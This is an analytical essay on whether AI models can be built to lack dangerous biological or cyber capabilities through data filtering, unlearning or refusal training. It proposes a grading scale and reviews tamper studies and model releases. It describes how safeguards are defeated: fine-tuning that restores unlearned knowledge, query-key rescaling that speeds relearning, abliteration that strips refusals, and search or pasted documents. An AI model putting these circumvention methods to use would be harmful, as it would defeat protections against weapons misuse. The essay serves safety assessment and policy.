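*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can make inferences of this kind. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without being shown examples or writing out any reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to interpret examples it is given later.

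A model can also learn a capability from small traces of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French. Users could still get basic French out of it. A filter that removes whole documents by subject would probably have kept most of those documents.

Filtering by date is a more demanding test of re-derivation, since it removes a discovery along with everything written about it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave a series of such models example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a few, and every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change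 to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

These results improved slowly as the models grew but remained far below those of models trained on the modern web. The date filter also let some later text through, so the 1930 model could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president.

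An attempt to recover twentieth-century physics did no better. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that later led to quantum theory and relativity. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon.

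These models were much weaker than current ones, and nobody would have expected them to match Einstein. Tests of stronger models give a mixed picture:

- Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress models' memory of well-known algorithms, then asked the models to work them out again. The models failed on nearly half. Some successes may have drawn on knowledge that the unlearning left behind, so the researchers treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit.
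- *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gave AI agents 40 research problems that other people had already solved. Without access to the solutions, the agents solved between none and three, depending on the model. When the researchers made them keep working, the best result rose to seven.

The *OpenFrontiers* agents had three hours for each problem, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes, so their low scores partly reflect how little time they spent. Recovering half of a set of famous algorithms is disappointing for anyone who hopes for an artificial inventor, but the same success rate would be alarming for weapons.

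Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that there are some things language models can't re-derive, even in principle. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from abduction, which proposes new premises to explain an observation. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have done Einstein's deductions if someone had supplied the premises, but that it lacks a mechanism for coming up with them.

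Even if this is right about general relativity, it is limited reassurance about weapons, because re-deriving a laboratory method rarely requires a new theory of nature. It mostly requires combining principles that are already in textbooks, and current models can do some of that. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, as 张's article describes. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, while noting that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. A filtered model would need to combine known ideas in much the same way to re-derive a laboratory method.

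Facts that someone had to measure are a better barrier. A model might answer general questions about fermentation well and still be unable to give the best temperature for a particular strain, if the answer can't be worked out from its training data.

### Ten missing steps

A simple calculation shows why a re-derivation that fails today may succeed with a later model. Suppose a task has ten steps, the filter has removed instructions for all of them, and the model can infer each step from general knowledge with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is *p*^10:

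| Chance of inferring each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of overall success. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, success becomes about 357 times as likely. An evaluator who tested the weaker model would probably see no successes in a hundred attempts and might conclude that the filter had eliminated the capability. The inability can fade without any change to the filter if the model gets better at science in general, which its developer is trying to achieve anyway.

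The steps in a real task are not independent. If they all depend on the same piece of understanding, a model that gets one right will tend to get the rest right too. In the extreme case, the chance of completing the whole task equals *p*, the chance of getting one step right, so even the weaker model would succeed half the time.

The calculation also allows only one try per step. If a user can tell when a step has failed and gets three tries at each, a *p* of 0.5 becomes 0.875, and the chance of finishing rises from 0.1% to about 26%. This applies more to a computer program that either runs or crashes than to a laboratory procedure where a mistake shows up weeks later.

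Other factors missing from the calculation favour the developer. Some steps are harder than others, and one very hard step can make the whole task likely to fail. If a model infers nine steps with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.001, it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. A filter might therefore be most effective if it removes a few measured facts that nothing else in the data implies, though this protection ends when someone publishes those facts. The calculation also leaves out the physical skill, materials and equipment that a person needs even with perfect instructions.

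### Could scaling trends serve as laws?

Many of the formulas engineers use to predict flow in a reactor are curves fitted to experiments, not derived from first principles, and the NRC accepts them within the range of those experiments. So the lack of a deeper theory doesn't rule out using a trend as a working law. If the effect of filtering changed smoothly across enough models, subjects and attacks, a developer could reasonably use that trend to predict how the next model would behave.

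The existing trends cover too small a range of model sizes to establish anything like a physical law. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 500 times as big as Rathi and Radford's largest. Rathi and Radford warn of possible "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering gets more effective as models grow, up to a point, and then gets less effective. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents that the filter missed, or from a few examples it found with a search tool. Glarou and Jaggi likewise caution that their results on medical knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters, don't establish that the trends extend to hazardous capabilities or bigger models.

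The effect of another kind of data filtering reversed over a much smaller range of model sizes. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on general web text with models trained on text selected for its educational value. At 240 million parameters, the educational text helped models judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a billion parameters, it lowered their accuracy on that task by 4.4 percentage points. The educational text improved performance in science at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

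That filter selected for quality, so the result doesn't mean that the effect of filtering out dangerous subjects will also reverse. The RBMK's void coefficient changed sign too, but physicists could explain that afterwards from the behaviour of neutrons. The developer of a language model may not know which condition to watch for a similar reversal.

It's also unclear which trend to use. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the compute slowdown grew with model size, which suggests that the protection gets stronger, but the fine-tuning needed to catch up shrank as a share of the original training, which suggests that it gets weaker. A reactor designer knows the fuel must not overheat and can judge every other measurement by what it implies about temperature. Nobody has established a comparable measurement for whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

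For now, the trends are useful for deciding what to test next. They could become something like engineering correlations if researchers reproduced them on much larger models and with several dangerous subjects, though they would still describe only the attacks that researchers had tried.

### When someone chooses the conditions

Suppose one prompt in a million gets dangerous help out of a filtered model. If prompts arrived at random, as storms and pipe breaks roughly do, a thousand of them would have about one chance in a thousand of including such a prompt. An attacker instead notices which prompts nearly work, adjusts them, and may post a successful one online. Anyone who reads the post can then almost certainly get the same help, even though the model hasn't changed.

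Attackers can also go round the limit on what the weights contain, which is the second gap in the information-theoretic argument. The model's answer depends on its weights and on whatever else it receives. If *Y* is the answer and *P* is everything the user supplies, including documents and search results, then

I(*S*; *Y*) ≤ I(*S*; *W*, *P*).

The theorem still holds if the user pastes in a document that contains the secret, but it no longer rules anything out. Further training has the same effect, because it adds to *D*. In the *OpenFrontiers* tests, agents with live web access solved up to 27 of the 40 problems instead of three. Across all the models, 167 of the 181 solutions came from attempts in which the agent had found and fetched a published solution.

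Passive reactors aren't immune to sabotage either. The IAEA bases passive safety on "natural laws, properties of materials and internally stored energy", but says that passive devices remain subject to "willful human interference". Its term "foolproof" covers only mistakes by people who mean well. Nuclear plants deal with saboteurs separately, with fences and guards. It might therefore seem unfair to require a filtered model to withstand deliberate attack when passive safety devices in reactors don't have to.

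Excluding sabotage still leaves a reactor designer with many accidents to prevent, from causes such as power cuts, broken pipes and tired operators. But when the hazard is that someone will use a model to make a weapon, deliberate effort is part of the hazard, so excluding it leaves only cases such as a curious student who stumbles on something dangerous. Even people who mean well can undo some of the protection, as when ordinary fine-tuning restored part of the filtered protein models' missing ability.

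Opponents may lack data, money or skill, and a filter can make them need more of each. Rathi and Radford add that a model must do a lot of reasoning to work out a forbidden subject for itself, which gives a monitoring system more to catch. That would help only while the developer keeps the weights private.

The comparison with natural law therefore fails for misuse in general, though it holds for an opponent who has the weights but has no other source for the missing fact and can't infer it from the information left in the model. Developers of open-weight models worry about a much stronger opponent.

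### The IAEA's definition applied to a model

Filtering training data is at least the kind of measure the IAEA's definition of inherent safety requires, because the data is the closest thing a model has to a material. It might even work for a single fact that nothing else in the data implies.

The IAEA requires that no change of any kind can make the design unsafe in that respect, but fine-tuning can do so for an AI model. A developer could reply that a fine-tuned model is a different model and needs its own assessment, just as a reactor with different materials would be a different plant. This is reasonable where somebody controls changes and carries out the new assessment, but usually nobody does this for an open-weight model.

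The reply fails completely for prompts and tools. Pasting a paper into the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the result is not a different model. A developer who treated pasting in text as outside the design would also be excluding one of the main uses of language models.

Inherent safety is also supposed to be deterministic, but the evidence for a filtered model consists of classifier error rates, test scores and a judgement about what the model might infer. That judgement has to be made again for each more capable model. A developer could claim certainty only for a particular fact, a particular set of weights, and a user who adds no relevant documents, tools or training. The weights can't prevent users from adding these, so someone would have to enforce that restriction.

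## Can degrees of designed inability be graded?

Most of the safety equipment in a reactor would fail the IAEA's definition of inherent safety. The IAEA sorts passive equipment into categories A to D by what it needs from outside. An assessor could similarly ask what has to stay true for an AI model to remain unable to do something dangerous.

The scale below is new and based on that question. No regulator, standards body or AI developer uses it, and others might reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

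| Grade | Why the model can't do the task | What someone must do to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Its inputs and outputs can't express the task | Build new inputs or outputs |
| Lasting ignorance | It lacks the knowledge, and can't use documents or tools that would supply it | Retrain the model |
| Conditional ignorance | It lacks the knowledge, but could use documents or tools that supplied it | Supply the missing knowledge |
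| Suppression | Its weights hold the knowledge, but something in them keeps it out of the answers | Draw out what is already there |

The grades run from the inability that depends least on what users do to the one that depends most. If the model has no channel, nothing a user supplies makes a difference. Conditional ignorance lasts only until someone gives the model a paper containing the information it lacks. Under suppression, the model still has the information, so an attacker doesn't need to supply it.

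A grade applies to one task at a time, just as the IAEA allows a design to be called inherently safe only with respect to a named hazard. A model can receive a grade only if it fails at the task. Chen and colleagues' filtered model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance score on harmful questions, so it would get no grade for that knowledge, even though filtering lowered the score.

Filters and monitors around a model fall outside the scale because they are active measures, which work only while someone keeps them running. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly leaves output filters off its list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models, because users can switch them off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* nonetheless recommends releasing such filters alongside open weights to prevent accidental misuse and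 deter unsophisticated attackers.

### Placing five models

As long as a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers train the model, a grader can treat the weights as fixed. Once the weights are public, the grade has to cover the versions that other people could make from them. The *Framework* assesses an open-weight model's capability in the same way, by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning.

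| Model and task | Weights private | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow protein model, writing laboratory instructions | No channel | No channel |
| The same model with viral proteins filtered out, predicting viral mutations | Lasting ignorance | Conditional ignorance |
| Filtered language model without tools | Conditional ignorance | Conditional ignorance |
| The same model with web search | No grade for knowledge that is online | No grade for knowledge that is online |
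| Unlearned language model | Suppression, unless tests show removal | Suppression, unless tests show removal |
| Language model trained to refuse | Suppression | Suppression |

The narrow scientific model has two rows because its grade depends on the task. A protein language model works only with amino acid sequences, so it cannot write laboratory instructions. Publishing its weights doesn't change that, because anyone who wanted instructions would have to train a language model to write them.

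A protein model can output a prediction about a viral protein. If the developer trained it on viral proteins, it has the ability and gets no grade for inability. If a filter removed those proteins from the training data and the model then fails at the task, the grade depends on who can train it. Users can't supply the missing knowledge by giving this kind of model a virology paper, so the inability lasts while the weights stay private. Once the weights are public, anyone can add the missing sequences through fine-tuning.

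Even without tools, a filtered language model can use documents that a user pastes into the prompt, as the *Deep Ignorance* models did, so it doesn't belong under lasting ignorance. Those models don't belong under suppression either, because fine-tuning them on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge. It should have done so if the knowledge were still in the weights.

Web search automatically supplies the documents missing from a model's training data. The weights still lack that information, but the model and the search tool together can do whatever the documents make possible. This leaves no inability to grade for anything available online. The model might still lack an unpublished laboratory result, and that inability could still be graded. The developer could block dangerous pages, but the block would be an active measure.

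An unlearned model is graded as suppression unless its developer has evidence that the knowledge is gone. According to the *Framework*, researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples can't teach a model virology, so a model that recovers the subject this way must have kept some knowledge of it. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one can remove the knowledge more thoroughly. If the new model relearns the subject about as slowly as one that was never trained on it, it qualifies as conditional ignorance. Even perfect unlearning would not usually qualify for a higher grade, because a model that reads well can regain the knowledge from a prompt that contains it.

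The refusing model is the hardest to defend as a case of inability, because it can do the task and declines to. But nearly the same is true of many unlearned models. In Reflection's tests, both kinds of model still picked out facts they no longer gave when asked directly, if they were offered possible answers one at a time. In both cases, safety depends on nobody drawing out knowledge that the weights contain, so both get the same grade. Suppression falls between lacking an ability and not using it, much as the IAEA describes its category D as an "intermediary zone between active and passive".

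### How a model moves down the scale

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts letters from the public. It starts with a filtered language model and replaces the layer that produces text with one that can only choose among 20 departments. The resulting model cannot give anyone a laboratory method as text, so its grade for that task is "no channel".

The company then publishes the weights. They still contain most of the original language model, so a programmer could make it write again by attaching a new text layer and training it briefly. The rebuilt model still hasn't been trained on what the filter removed, so its grade is now conditional ignorance. If the programmer then connects it to a search engine, it can look up the missing material, and no grade of inability applies.

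If the company had started with a model trained to refuse, publication would have moved it directly from no channel to suppression. Someone who only sent letters to the two sorting models could not have told them apart.

A developer can also lower a model's grade without publishing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. One of the levels usually called "closed" lets customers fine-tune the model through the company's own service. A customer with that access could supply missing protein sequences without holding the weights, unless the company checked the training data.

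Tools complicate grading further. A reactor's cooling system takes the category of its least passive part, but a combination of AI systems can be more dangerous than any of its parts. A protein model can't plan an experiment, and a filtered language model may be unable to predict the effect of a viral mutation, but an agent that uses both models might manage both tasks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, warns that such combinations may create capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either technology alone. The grade therefore has to apply to the whole system that people will use. The *Framework* recommends retesting after any material change in tools or in how the developer releases the model, and it seems right to regrade the system then too.

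### Comparison with published schemes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) is the most useful scheme to test the scale against, because it covers many of the same methods. It sorts safeguards by function. "Capability limitation" covers filtering, unlearning, distillation and false learning, an experimental method in which a developer trains the model on plausible but wrong instructions. "Behavioral alignment" covers refusal training. Monitoring and access control have their own classes. The taxonomy does not recommend a best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to attack.

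Both the scale and this taxonomy separate monitors from changes to the model. However, the taxonomy groups unlearning with filtering, while the scale usually groups it with refusal. They differ because the taxonomy sorts methods by what developers want them to do, and the scale sorts models by what their inability turns out to depend on. The taxonomy includes the caveat that unlearning may be reversible with modest effort.

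The grade for false learning can depend on whether the model ever learned the correct method. If it learned the correct method before the false instructions, that method may still be in its weights, which would be suppression. If it saw only the false version, a user could correct it with an accurate document, which would be conditional ignorance.

Other schemes rank safeguards by how well they perform. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests how well deployed systems resist widely available jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and sets a minimal standard. A model that refuses harmful requests and runs behind good monitors could do very well there while getting the lowest grade on this scale. The leaderboard's results suit a customer choosing a chatbot, who needs to know how well its safeguards work now. Someone deciding whether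 to publish a model's weights needs to know which safeguards would remain after release.

*TamperBench* (2026) is closer to the second question because it compares how well open-weight models withstand fine-tuning and other tampering. It measures a safeguard's strength against particular attacks, whereas the scale doesn't measure strength.

The scale is also harder to apply than the IAEA's categories, which depend on easily checked features such as whether a valve needs a battery. No one can directly observe whether a model has lost knowledge or is suppressing it, and the best available evidence, its response to further training, can be ambiguous. For example, fine-tuning a filtered protein model on non-viral proteins improved its predictions about viral ones. The training may have brought out knowledge already in the weights, or it may have taught the model general patterns that also apply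 to viruses. The line between conditional ignorance and suppression is therefore the least certain part of the scale.

### Why recovery cost needs a separate figure

The IAEA warns that a category describes how a system works, not how reliable it is, and the same applies to these grades. Conditional ignorance describes how a filter is supposed to protect people, but a careless filter might leave enough material in the training data for the model to succeed after a little prompting. A carefully trained refusal, meanwhile, might stop nearly everyone who doesn't have the weights.

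A grade also leaves out how hard the inability is to reverse. This difficulty can vary greatly within one grade, as it did among the filtered language models in earlier experiments.

Rosati and colleagues found a serious problem with ranking models only by the effort needed to recover a dangerous capability. When a language model processes text, it multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying every query by 8 and dividing every key by 8 leaves the products and the model's answers the same, but changes how fast the model learns.

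A toy model shows why. Its output is *a* × *b*, and training has to raise the output from 1 to 2. Each step of ordinary training changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*. With a step size of 0.01:

- If *a* and *b* are both 1, both rise to 1.01, and the output becomes 1.02.
- If *a* is 8 and *b* is 0.125, *a* rises to about 8.001 and *b* to 0.205, and the output becomes 1.64.

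Both versions gave the same output before training, but the rescaled one moved about 32 times as far in a single step.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which they fine-tuned on questions about weapons-related biology for 293 steps:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
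| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without extra data or training, rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made an unfiltered model look harder to tamper with than a filtered one. A ranking by the measured effort needed to recover a dangerous capability could therefore put a model trained on all the dangerous material above one trained on much less of it.

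These results don't go far enough to support Rosati and colleagues' suggestion that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering once such rescaling is taken into account. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind on unseen questions, though with three runs of each model the gap could be chance. The runs were also short compared with the 10,000 steps in the original study. The experiment does establish that the effort needed to recover a capability depends on the attack, and that a cleverer attacker may need much less. *TamperBench* cites a similar pattern in the wider field, where developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

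The cost also depends on who is paying. The *Framework* describes four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced groups, whose money, data and computing are comparable to a developer's.

A professional team can restore the capability once and publish the result, so an ordinary user may never have to pay the full cost. If the work costs the team $50,000 and 1,000 people download the model, that is $50 per download, and the downloaders pay none of it. For an open-weight model, the relevant cost is therefore that to the most capable group willing to share the result.

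Recovering a removed capability can also become easier while the grade stays the same, for example as coding agents take over work that, according to GovAI, has historically needed time and skill.

An assessor should therefore report the grade together with the cost, the attack and the date. For the largest filtered protein model in the AI Security Institute's study, the entry might read: "Guessing amino acids in viral proteins: conditional ignorance if the weights are public. Recovery cost in October 2026: $47 to $79 of computing, using mostly public sequences." A regulator would know from the grade to ask who has the missing sequences, and from the cost that nearly anyone with the skill to use them could afford to.

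## What would a developer have to demonstrate to earn credit?

A grade and a recovery cost describe an inability, but they don't settle whether anyone should relax a rule because of it. The NRC credited passive reactors only after designers had shown that each feature worked, that the features worked together, and that there was enough data to trust predictions about a plant nobody had built. An assessor could ask similar things of a developer who has left a dangerous capability out of an AI model:

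1. Does the model fail at the dangerous task when evaluators test it alone?
2. Does it still fail after someone adds tools, documents and further training?
3. Do results from small models predict what happens in large ones?
4. Has anyone outside the company repeated the tests?
5. What still needs checking after release?

### Testing the model alone

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote a safety case template for showing that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template follows the steps of an inability argument, from listing possible attacks to testing the model on proxy tasks. The strongest models can now carry out many of the attacks it was meant to rule out, but the same structure would suit a strong model that a developer built to lack one skill.

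A claim about design also requires an unfiltered twin, a model trained the same way but without the data filter. Otherwise, a developer could take credit for a filter that did nothing, because the model would have failed the capability tests anyway. The *Deep Ignorance* and protein-model studies both used twins. But if a flagship model costs $50 million to train, a complete twin costs another $50 million, so few developers are likely to train one. A cheaper option is to train a filtered and an unfiltered version from the same partly trained model, which measures only the effect of filtering in the later stages.

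The test also has to measure the skill itself. In their attempts to remove Perl programming, Proud and Fram tracked the probability a model assigned to correct programs, which takes less work than running the programs it writes. When this probability had fallen past the same threshold, models altered by one method had lost 76% to 93% of their working Perl, while models altered by another had lost only 8% to 15%. A developer who reported only the probability could have claimed to remove a skill that the model mostly retained.

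### Adding tools, documents and training

The best-known answer to the second question is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 with the open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by trial and error, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment.

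The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed-weight model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" level for biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model might have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than most because the biology experiment combined further training with web access, the kind of combination that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. But it relies on two assumptions. One is that OpenAI's researchers were at least as good at this kind of attack as anyone who would later download the model. They probably were in August 2025, but the weights are still available, and attackers' data and tools have improved since. The other is that the evaluations measured the abilities that matter, so that a score below o3's meant less danger.

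Thinking Machines Lab used a similar approach for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July 2026. The company tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without safeguards, and ran a fine-tuning study to find its worst-case abilities (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

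That is a comparison with other models, so it doesn't show that Inkling lacks any particular capability. A series of such comparisons can also permit a large increase in danger. Suppose each new model is 5% more capable than the last and its developer calls the difference immaterial. After ten releases, the newest model is 63% more capable than the one at the start. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that staying behind the frontier isn't enough, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

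Both companies based their conclusions on tests of what their models could not do, rather than on how the models were designed. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data, but its conclusion came from measuring the fine-tuned model's performance. Thinking Machines Lab calls the use of data curation to reduce dangerous capabilities an open research question.

### Recovery cost as a margin

No change to a model's weights can make recovery impossible, as Proud and Fram point out, because an attacker with enough computing could train a new model from scratch. A developer can only make recovery expensive. They express the goal as a limit on what an attacker with a budget *B* can achieve:

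highest dangerous score after any attack costing up to *B* ≤ τ,

where τ (tau) is the highest score the assessor will tolerate. The condition has to hold for every format of question and for the file that people download.

Dividing the recovery cost by the attacker's budget gives a margin, much like the margin between the 120 pounds per square inch that a runaway reaction can reach and the 200 that its vessel can hold. The following example uses invented numbers and an assumed attacker with $20,000:

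| Cost of restoring the capability | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Data | $50,000 | $0, because someone has published a suitable collection |
| Skilled work | $40,000 | $5,000, because coding agents do most of it |
| Total | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Margin over a $20,000 attacker | 6 | 1 |

The margin disappears within a year even though nobody has changed the weights. There was never a margin against a group with $500,000, since $120,000 is less than a quarter of that budget. An assessor therefore has to specify which attacker the margin is meant to stop.

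A margin of 1.7 is enough for a pressure vessel because engineers know the strength of steel quite accurately. A model's recovery cost is only the cost of the cheapest attack testers have found so far. If outsiders find one that costs a tenth as much, a margin of 6 becomes 0.6.

Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained some models to withstand abliteration, the edit that strips out refusals. After that attack, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But eight steps of fine-tuning broke both kinds of model. A developer has to calculate the margin from the easiest attack of any type, so a defence that makes only one attack harder adds nothing to it.

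A large margin may also be pointless if anyone can download another model that already has the missing capability. An attacker would not spend $120,000 restoring the capability to one model when they could get it free in another. The margin protects people only while the capability is scarce, which is a reason to want several developers to leave out the same capability.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

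Westinghouse could use a quarter-height model of its reactor because it had worked out which quantities had to match between the model and the full-size reactor. Developers have no comparable method for applying data-filtering results from small models to larger ones, and the largest open-weight models now have about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

A developer could build confidence by making a blind prediction, like the one the NRC asked Westinghouse to make for its heat exchanger. The developer could train filtered models in several small sizes, write down the score it expects from the full-size model and the effort needed to recover the filtered capability, and only then test that model. If the predictions kept coming true, assessors could start to rely on them. The filtering experiments so far have fitted trends to small models but have not used them to make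 and test such a prediction.

Developers can avoid the extrapolation by making the comparison at full size, which serves the same purpose as building a prototype reactor. The result applies to one model and one filtering method, so they would have to repeat the comparison if either changed much.

### Outside testers

OpenAI's own staff carried out the gpt-oss study. Thinking Machines Lab allowed more outside scrutiny of Inkling by giving four organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied how the model treated vulnerable users. But the company chose the testers and drew the overall conclusion itself. The NRC, by contrast, paid for its own tests in Japan of the AP600 reactor design.

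Governments have begun to do something similar. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in between and published their results on 23 July. According to CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

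The timing matters because a bad result could still have changed the decision to publish, although only Moonshot could have acted on it. The testers did not try to fine-tune K3. For biological weapons, an outside fine-tuning test would need a collection of the material the developer had removed, so only a few organisations could run one safely, and government institutes seem the obvious candidates.

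### What can wait until after release

The first AP1000 plants had to pass tests that no laboratory could perform, and the regulator could have kept shut any plant that failed. A developer that keeps its weights private can similarly switch off a search tool, stop offering fine-tuning or withdraw the model. It could therefore accept credit that lapses when the effort needed to recover the dangerous capability drops below an agreed margin.

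A developer that releases open weights can't recall the copies if someone later finds a $50 way to restore a capability. Checks after release can only inform its next decision. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence before release, and the safety margin has to cover improvements in attacks for as long as people might use the model.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes to release models in stages, starting with monitored access, then perhaps allowing fine-tuning on the company's own servers, then releasing open weights if the evidence supports it. The middle stage is useful for testing a claim that a model lacks a capability by design, because outsiders can try to restore the capability while the company can still intervene. It would be a weak test unless it lasted long enough for serious attempts.

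### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest public example of deliberate filtering is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Moonshot offered it on its own servers in late October 2026 and published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was training it to carry out attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the two sources that the company identified: security material in the general training data, and security exercises among the tasks that the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

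It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal, using an unpublished test of its own. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, explains that the tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to take control of the program in an isolated environment, with no strict limit on time. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores for four models:

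| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Few developers have published a comparison like this, and Moonshot made it on a full-size model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Filtering had a small effect, reducing the unfiltered version's 57.2-point gain over K3 by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain apparently came from getting better at programming in general, which fits the earlier suspicion that attacking and repairing software require much the same knowledge.

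With a few more attempts, the filtered version might match the unfiltered version's score. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, solving 81% of tasks in three attempts would mean a success rate of about 42% per attempt. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this probably overstates how much extra attempts help. Chance could also explain some of the gap. With 100 tasks in the test, a difference of 9.5 points would be borderline statistically significant.

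Moonshot also filtered only part of the model's training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so both versions kept whatever K3 had already learned. Antipov notes that nobody knows how hard it would be to restore the weakened skills. This hardly matters for a model that still solves four tasks in five, because an attacker could use it as it is, and it would get no grade on the scale of inability.

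Moonshot aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It didn't claim that the model was unable to attack software. By that standard, the removal may have achieved something, because the model ranked above DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test before the removal and below it afterwards. The company also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that nobody has checked.

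Outside test results came out in December, about a month after the weights were released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on the institute's new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. On a small company network with basic protections, Kimi completed a 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version that started from outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model broke into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

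Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove. Each successful attack cost about $42. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and ten attempts are too few to rule out modest differences between the models.

These tests support Moonshot's claim that the model was not at the frontier. They do not verify its figures for the removal, because AISI tested only the released version and did not test exploit writing, which Moonshot had measured. Repeating the Chrome test from July would not verify those figures either, because it used different software and rules from Moonshot's test. K3 did not run code of its choice in any of the 41 Chrome tasks, but it solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, which also required running such code.

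### Relief that already exists

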